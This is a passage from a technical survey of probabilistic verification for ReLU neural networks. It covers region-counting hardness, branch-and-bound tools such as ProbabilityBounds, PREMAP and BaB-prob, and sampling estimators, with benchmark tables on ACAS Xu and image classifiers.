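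The exponents can still be large. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six layers, the bound on the number of regions grows like n³⁰ in the width n, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by about a billion. The average-case heuristic grows only like n⁵, so the same doubling multiplies it by 32.

The depth must be fixed too, even with a single input. A deep network can apply the tent map n times and record, before each application, whether the current value is above or below 1/2. Each of the 2ⁿ segments produces a different combination of n bits, and later layers can check whether those bits satisfy a Boolean formula. Steep clipped ramps make the bits exactly 0 or 1 whenever the final tent value y is between 1/4 and 3/4, which happens on half of every segment. If the output is 1/4 − |y − 1/2|, minus 1 for each unsatisfied clause, and positive outputs count as violations, then the violation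 rate is k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k is the number of satisfying assignments. Computing this rate is therefore #P-hard, even though every region is an interval.

The input dimension probably cannot be removed from the exponent either. Stargalla and colleagues note that recent results imply that counting linear regions is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, n₀, for networks with at least two hidden layers under the four function-based definitions. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can therefore count the regions in time equal to some function of n₀ multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size.

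## 2023–2026: bounding the violating volume without visiting every region

An exact sum treats every activation region separately, even where the outputs are far from the unsafe set. Since 2023, several programs have avoided much of this work with branch and bound. They split the input domain into disjoint pieces, bound the network's output on each piece, and stop splitting a piece once the bounds prove it entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Such a piece may cover many activation regions that the program never has to find.

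### Deciding a whole piece at once

The bounds come from replacing each unstable ReLU with two straight lines. If a neuron's pre-activation h lies between l < 0 and u > 0 on the piece, then

αh ≤ max(0, h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Stable neurons are already linear on the piece. Substituting the lines through the layers gives two affine functions of the input, one below the network's output everywhere on the piece and one above it. The extreme values of an affine function on a box are easy to find, because each input can take either end of its range independently of the others. CROWN, a widely used program of this kind, can bound many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

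The earlier example on the unit square shows how a single piece can cover parts of more than one activation region. Its output is f = max(0, x + y − 1) + max(0, x − y), an output above 1/2 is a violation, and the violating area is 5/16. We first cut the square into four quarters. On the lower left quarter, x + y − 1 is never positive and x − y is at most 1/2, so f is at most 1/2 and the whole quarter is safe, although it covers parts of two regions. The upper left quarter is safe by the same argument with the neurons exchanged. The two right-hand quarters are undecided, so we cut each at x = 3/4. To the right of the cut, setting α = 1 gives f ≥ (x + y − 1) + (x − y) = 2x − 1. This is above 1/2 except on the edge x = 3/4, which has no area, so those two boxes are unsafe.

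| Boxes | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on the violating area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |

The last column follows from simple bookkeeping. Every input proved unsafe violates the property, and any other violating input must lie in an undecided piece. Hence

volume proved unsafe ≤ violating volume ≤ volume proved unsafe + volume undecided.

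The difference between the two bounds is the undecided volume. Further splitting can move volume out of the undecided set but never back into it, so the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall. A program can stop at any time and report valid bounds. Because the pieces are disjoint, the volume proved unsafe is the sum of the volumes of the unsafe pieces.

### Boxes: ProVe_SLR, ε-ProVe and ProbabilityBounds

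If every piece is a box, its volume is the product of its side lengths. This avoids the #P-hard volume calculation for a general polytope, but the number of boxes then becomes the problem. The one-neuron network from the hardness proof has a single activation region, yet no finite set of boxes exactly fits its slanted safety boundary.

ProVe_SLR (2023) and ε-ProVe (2024) both split the input space into boxes. ProVe_SLR is a parallel solver for Marzari and colleagues' #DNN-Verification problem. It computes the exact violation rate, but if the boundary is slanted, it can do so only on a finite grid of inputs. ε-ProVe uses sampling and gives an upper bound on the rate that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

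In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) presented ProbabilityBounds, which reports the running lower and upper bounds. It takes the undecided boxes with the largest probability, applies CROWN to all of them together, and halves those that remain undecided. It chooses which input to halve by trying each one and comparing the results using a faster but rougher bounding method. The inputs need not be uniformly distributed, as long as the probability of a box has a simple formula.

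The bounds are valid after every step. They also converge to the true value if the safety boundary has zero probability and the program keeps halving every input. The heuristic that worked best in the experiments doesn't guarantee this repeated halving, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it. A variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals does guarantee it and performs about as well.

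Boetius and colleagues compared the three programs on property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks:

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 3.61% in 65 s |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 0.73% in 20 s |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min | 4.52% in 57 s |

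Within an hour, the gap was below 0.7 percentage points on all three networks. The ProVe_SLR times come from its developers, who used a more powerful computer, so if anything the table understates the speedup. In 13 of 36 comparisons with ε-ProVe, ProbabilityBounds reached a tighter guaranteed bound before ε-ProVe produced its statistical one.

The table also shows that the gap for N₄,₃ and N₅,₈ shrank by a factor of only 2.6 between one minute and one hour. At that pace, each halving of the gap would take about 19 times as long as the run so far, compared with about 4 times for N₄,₉. Two measurements are too few to establish a rule, but a geometric estimate gives a similar figure. The undecided boxes lie along the safety boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. Halving their sides therefore halves their total volume and multiplies their number by 2 to the power n₀ −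 1, which is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine.

Boetius and colleagues used a benchmark on personal income to separate the effect of a network's size from that of its inputs. They checked whether networks with one to eight input variables treated men and women similarly. With a single layer of ten neurons, their verifier took less than 30 minutes for up to seven variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, the running time hardly changed even when the hidden layer had 10,000 neurons. That result is weaker than it looks because the four variables have only 38,000 possible combinations, which limits any network to 38,000 activation patterns on them, and because the larger networks did not predict income any better.

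### ProbStar and probabilistic hulls

ProbStar (2023) stays closer to enumeration. It keeps the star sets of the exact cutting method, assigns probabilities to them, and drops any branch whose probability is below a chosen threshold. The dropped branches are left undecided. Each may contain many activation regions that the program then doesn't have to visit, but it still has to split the more probable branches neuron by neuron. It works only for ReLU networks.

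Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, returned to boxes and tried to place the cuts better. Halving a box can leave the safety boundary running through both halves. Their program samples points in the box, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary, and fits a regression tree to them. Each of the tree's cuts is perpendicular to an input axis and chosen to separate safe samples from unsafe ones. CROWN then checks each resulting box, which the paper calls a probabilistic hull. The samples determine only where the program cuts, so an unlucky sample can slow the program but cannot invalidate the bounds.

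They also tested property 2 of ACAS Xu, but their figures are not comparable with those above. Boetius and colleagues took the property from the paper that introduced it, where a violation means that the score for "clear of conflict" is the largest of the five. Li and colleagues describe an output as unsafe when that score is the smallest, which is the network's way of choosing the advisory. They also drew the inputs from a Gaussian distribution instead of a uniform one. These are five of their nine networks:

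| Network | Safe probability, hulls | Safe probability, ProbStar | Time, hulls | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0.985–1.000 | 0.934–0.997 | 47 s | 316 s |
| N₂,₂ | 0.924–0.992 | 0.893–0.980 | 241 s | 430 s |
| N₂,₉ | 0.954–1.000 | 0.880–1.000 | 249 s | 747 s |
| N₃,₇ | 0.924–1.000 | 0.912–0.998 | 386 s | 465 s |
| N₅,₃ | 0.973–1.000 | 0.954–1.000 | 81 s | 145 s |

Across the nine networks, the undecided probability was between 0.015 and 0.076 for the hulls and between 0.046 and 0.120 for ProbStar. The hulls left less undecided on every network, but ProbStar proved a larger probability to be unsafe on eight of the nine, which gave it lower upper bounds on safety. If both sets of bounds are valid, combining them gives a range of 0.924–0.980 for N₂,₂, narrower than either program's range alone.

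Ordinary branch and bound, which always halved the longest side, exceeded the two-hour limit on all nine networks. A run could finish only when every undecided box had a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, so it may have reached useful bounds before the limit, but the table of results omits them. In a separate test on networks with a smooth activation function, the researchers recorded the bounds. After up to 30 minutes, the undecided probability was between 0.016 and 0.232 for ordinary halving and between 0.014 and 0.078 for the hulls.

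The comparison also favours the hulls in one respect, because Li and colleagues chose the settings by trying 250 combinations on N₁,₆, the network on which the method then had its smallest gap. Even so, at least 7,600 undecided boxes remained, since their total probability was 0.076 and each had a probability of at most 10⁻⁵.

The gaps were much wider for rocket-landing controllers, which have more inputs (nine) than an ACAS Xu network but only a third as many hidden neurons (100). Depending on the network and the property, the hulls left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided, and ProbStar left between 36% and 83%. The gaps were wider partly because the programs used a coarser stopping rule, ignoring regions with a probability below 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵.

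### Polytopes that follow the boundary

A box counts only if it is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. PREMAP, the preimage method of Zhang and colleagues, can also use part of an undecided piece. The inputs in the piece where the affine lower bound on the output exceeds the violation threshold certainly violate the property, and they form a polytope. The affine upper bound gives a larger polytope that contains every violating input in the piece. PREMAP adjusts the slopes α to make the inner polytope as large as possible or the outer one as small as possible.

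On the unit square, setting α = 1 for both neurons gives the inner polytope x > 3/4 before any cut. Its area is 1/4, and the six boxes above gave no larger lower bound.

PREMAP can cut pieces either at a value of one input or where a neuron switches. Cutting the square along x + y = 1 makes h₁ linear on both sides. The total area of the inner polytopes is then 9/32, and that of the outer ones is 2/3. Cutting both halves along x = y makes the network linear on every piece, and both totals become 5/16. Unlike cutting into boxes, cutting where neurons switch therefore gives an exact answer once no neuron is unstable. In a deeper layer, a neuron's switching surface may be bent, so PREMAP cuts along a plane derived from the neuron's linear bounds, which keeps the pieces convex and disjoint.

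On the nine vertical collision avoidance networks (VCAS) mentioned earlier, PREMAP's approximations were much faster to compute than the exact set. The exact set for the first advisory, which has 131 polytopes on average, took 6,363 seconds. PREMAP took 10.8 seconds, about 590 times less, to compute an inner approximation with 15 polytopes and 90.8% of the exact volume. An outer approximation with 104.1% of the exact volume took one second and needed only one polytope. Extending the inner approximation to the remaining 9% of the volume could take many more polytopes.

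In other tests, the number of polytopes grew with the target coverage. The growth was roughly proportional for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. For an aircraft controller with two layers of 256 neurons and six output conditions, the number rose steeply as the target approached 100%.

With few inputs, cutting at input values was usually better, as these inner approximations with a target of 75% show:

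| Controller | Polytopes with input cuts | Polytopes with neuron cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 3 | 106 |
| Lunar lander | 36 | 134 |
| Aircraft | 2 | 226 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that one input cut can stabilize several neurons, while a neuron cut directly stabilizes only one. But with hundreds of inputs, comparing all possible input cuts takes too much time and memory, so they used neuron cuts for images.

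Every input in an inner polytope is guaranteed to lead to the specified outputs, but PREMAP only estimates the polytopes' volumes by random sampling. To prove that a property holds for at least 90% of the inputs, one would still have to compute the volumes exactly or bound them from below. This is feasible for a few polytopes in four dimensions but not in 784 dimensions.

### BaB-prob: splitting neurons in high dimensions

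*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses only neuron cuts. Each branch fixes certain neurons as active or inactive. The linear bounds turn these conditions and the output condition into two sets of linear inequalities, and the probabilities of satisfying them give a lower and an upper bound for the branch. The program sums the bounds over all branches, then splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds.

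A branch without unstable neurons has equal lower and upper bounds, so the program must finish after finitely many splits. One version always splits an unstable neuron in the earliest possible layer, so it is in effect the layer-by-layer enumeration of regions, except that it can stop early. The other version gives priority to the neurons that should tighten the output bounds most, and it did better on convolutional networks.

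The programs had to decide whether an input with small Gaussian noise keeps its correct label with probability at least 95%. The table gives the share of cases each program decided within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it shows the results of the better version. PROVEN, an older method, computes linear bounds once and never splits.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
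| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Neuron cuts extended the method to inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But deciding whether a probability is above or below 95% is easier than measuring it. If the first bounds are 0.96 and 1, the program can stop even though they are four percentage points apart. Many cases needed no splitting. On a CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, PROVEN alone decided 93% of the cases.

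Branch probabilities are also hard to compute in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete if these probabilities are exact. In their experiments they estimated the probabilities by sampling, so their answers are statistical, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

### Plain sampling

If a statistical answer is acceptable, the simplest method is to draw random inputs, run the network on them and count the violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate is within ε of the true violation rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

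ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 38,005 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of regions or the number of network inputs. Running an ACAS Xu network on that many samples takes about half a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

Sampling cannot give certainty, because the samples may miss the violating inputs. If one input in a million violates the property, 38,005 samples will contain no violation about 96% of the time. Finding no violation shows, with 99.9% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 0.018%. For this reason, Boetius and colleagues prefer guaranteed bounds in critical applications.

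An error of one percentage point is also too coarse for rare violations. If the violation rate is p, finding one violating input takes 1/p samples on average. With n samples, the estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), so reducing that error to 10% takes about 100/p samples. For N₄,₉, with a rate of 0.15%, this is about 67,000 samples, which is still far less work than an hour of branch and bound. A rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion samples. Branch and bound can do better at such low rates if its bounds prove large parts of the domain safe.

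### Short overlapping lists and long disjoint ones

All the methods that split the domain keep their pieces disjoint, even if that means more pieces. Overlap can be handled without inclusion–exclusion, which takes a great deal of computation.

If the violating set is a union of k half-spaces, it can be split into at most k disjoint polytopes by putting the half-spaces in any order and assigning each violating input to the first one that contains it. In the unit-square example, the half-plane x > 3/4 contributes 1/4 and the other two contribute 1/32 each, for a total of 5/16. The sum uses three areas, compared with four activation regions.

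The list can grow quickly if each overlapping piece has several walls, because an input can lie outside an earlier piece in several ways. Suppose an input has 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, grouped in ten pairs, and violates the property if both numbers in at least one pair are above 1/2. Ten overlapping boxes, one for each pair, describe the violating set. An input lies outside a box if the first number of that pair is at most 1/2, or if the first is above 1/2 and the second is not. These two cases are disjoint, so removing each earlier box from a new one doubles the number of pieces, and the full list has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 disjoint boxes.

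For an approximate answer, the ten overlapping boxes are enough. An estimator that Karp and Luby introduced for counting the solutions of logical formulas picks one of the boxes with probability proportional to its volume, draws a random point in it, and counts how many of the boxes contain that point. If c is this number, then

volume of the union = (sum of the volumes) × (average of 1/c).

A point that lies in c pieces has c chances of being drawn, and the factor 1/c corrects for this. With k pieces the average is at least 1/k, so the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows at most in proportion to k. In the example, 10,000 samples give a standard error of at most about 1.3% of the volume. Every sample lies in the violating set, so rare violations are no harder to measure than common ones. However, the method requires finding the pieces first, knowing their volumes and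 being able to draw random points from them.

An overlapping list takes less computation when it is much shorter than a disjoint one and a statistical estimate is enough, or when the part of the domain it doesn't cover is one convex polytope, whose volume can be subtracted from the domain's. A disjoint list is better for guaranteed bounds, because each new piece adds its volume to the lower bound and the program can stop before the list is complete. If the pieces overlap, their volumes may add up to more than the true volume.

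Direct evidence on neural networks is limited. Invprop, a program that refines its bounds by working back from the output condition, describes an inner approximation as what remains after removing a union of polytopes. On a parking task with two inputs, Zhang and colleagues found that Invprop took 2.4 seconds to cover 91% of the target set, while PREMAP took 1.1 seconds to cover 95% with four disjoint polytopes. For outer approximations, Invprop was slightly faster and tighter. These differences are small, and two inputs are too few to show how the two kinds of description would compare on a larger problem.

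### Whether the region explosion goes away

On many networks, branch and bound can reach a fixed, moderate accuracy without the region explosion. As the required accuracy rises, the explosion tends to return, but at first only near the safety boundary. One piece can cover thousands of regions far from the boundary, but an exact answer usually requires a separate cut for each region the boundary crosses, because the boundary's slope changes from region to region.

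The average-case heuristic gives a rough estimate of how many regions the safety boundary crosses, if the boundary behaves like the switching surface of one more neuron. In the counting argument for hyperplanes, a new hyperplane crosses as many cells as the existing hyperplanes would form in a space with one fewer dimension. A network with N neurons and n₀ inputs should then have about N^{n₀−1}/(n₀ − 1)! regions on the boundary, which is a share of n₀/N if N is much larger than n₀. For an ACAS Xu network, this is about 340 million regions out of 20 billion, or one in 60. Ignoring the rest saves a lot of computation, but the number of regions left still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

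The saving disappears in high dimensions. A single layer of 1,000 neurons with 784 inputs realises almost all of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ activation patterns, and the same is true in 783 dimensions. By this estimate, the boundary would cross nearly every region in the whole input space. The saving can be much larger on a small domain, because most of the boundary may lie outside it.

For some networks, such as the composed tent map, even a loose bound on the violating volume requires a number of pieces that grows exponentially with depth. With L layers, the violating inputs form intervals of length 2⁻ᴸ, separated by safe intervals that are no longer than that. A convex piece that is entirely safe or entirely violating must fit inside one of these intervals, so classifying half of the domain takes at least 2ᴸ⁻¹ pieces, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ for 60 layers. Plain sampling needs only 38,005 inputs to estimate the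 violation rate of 1/2 to within one percentage point, assuming the network is evaluated with enough numerical precision.

Experiments on images show both outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, letting all 784 pixels vary slightly around a given image. PREMAP tried to cover at least 75% of the correctly classified inputs with disjoint polytopes:

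| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

Two polytopes were enough for the smallest domain, subject to sampling error in the estimated coverage. Raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.09 increased the number needed to 563, although the input dimension stayed the same.

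The same classifier was harder to analyse when fewer pixels varied but each could take any value from 0 to 1. For a central patch of 3 × 3 pixels, one polytope covered all correctly classified inputs. For a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, 678 polytopes covered 43% of such inputs, and for a patch of 8 × 7 pixels in a corner, 954 polytopes covered 21%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase in polytopes to the number of unstable neurons, which grows quickly when pixels can take any value.
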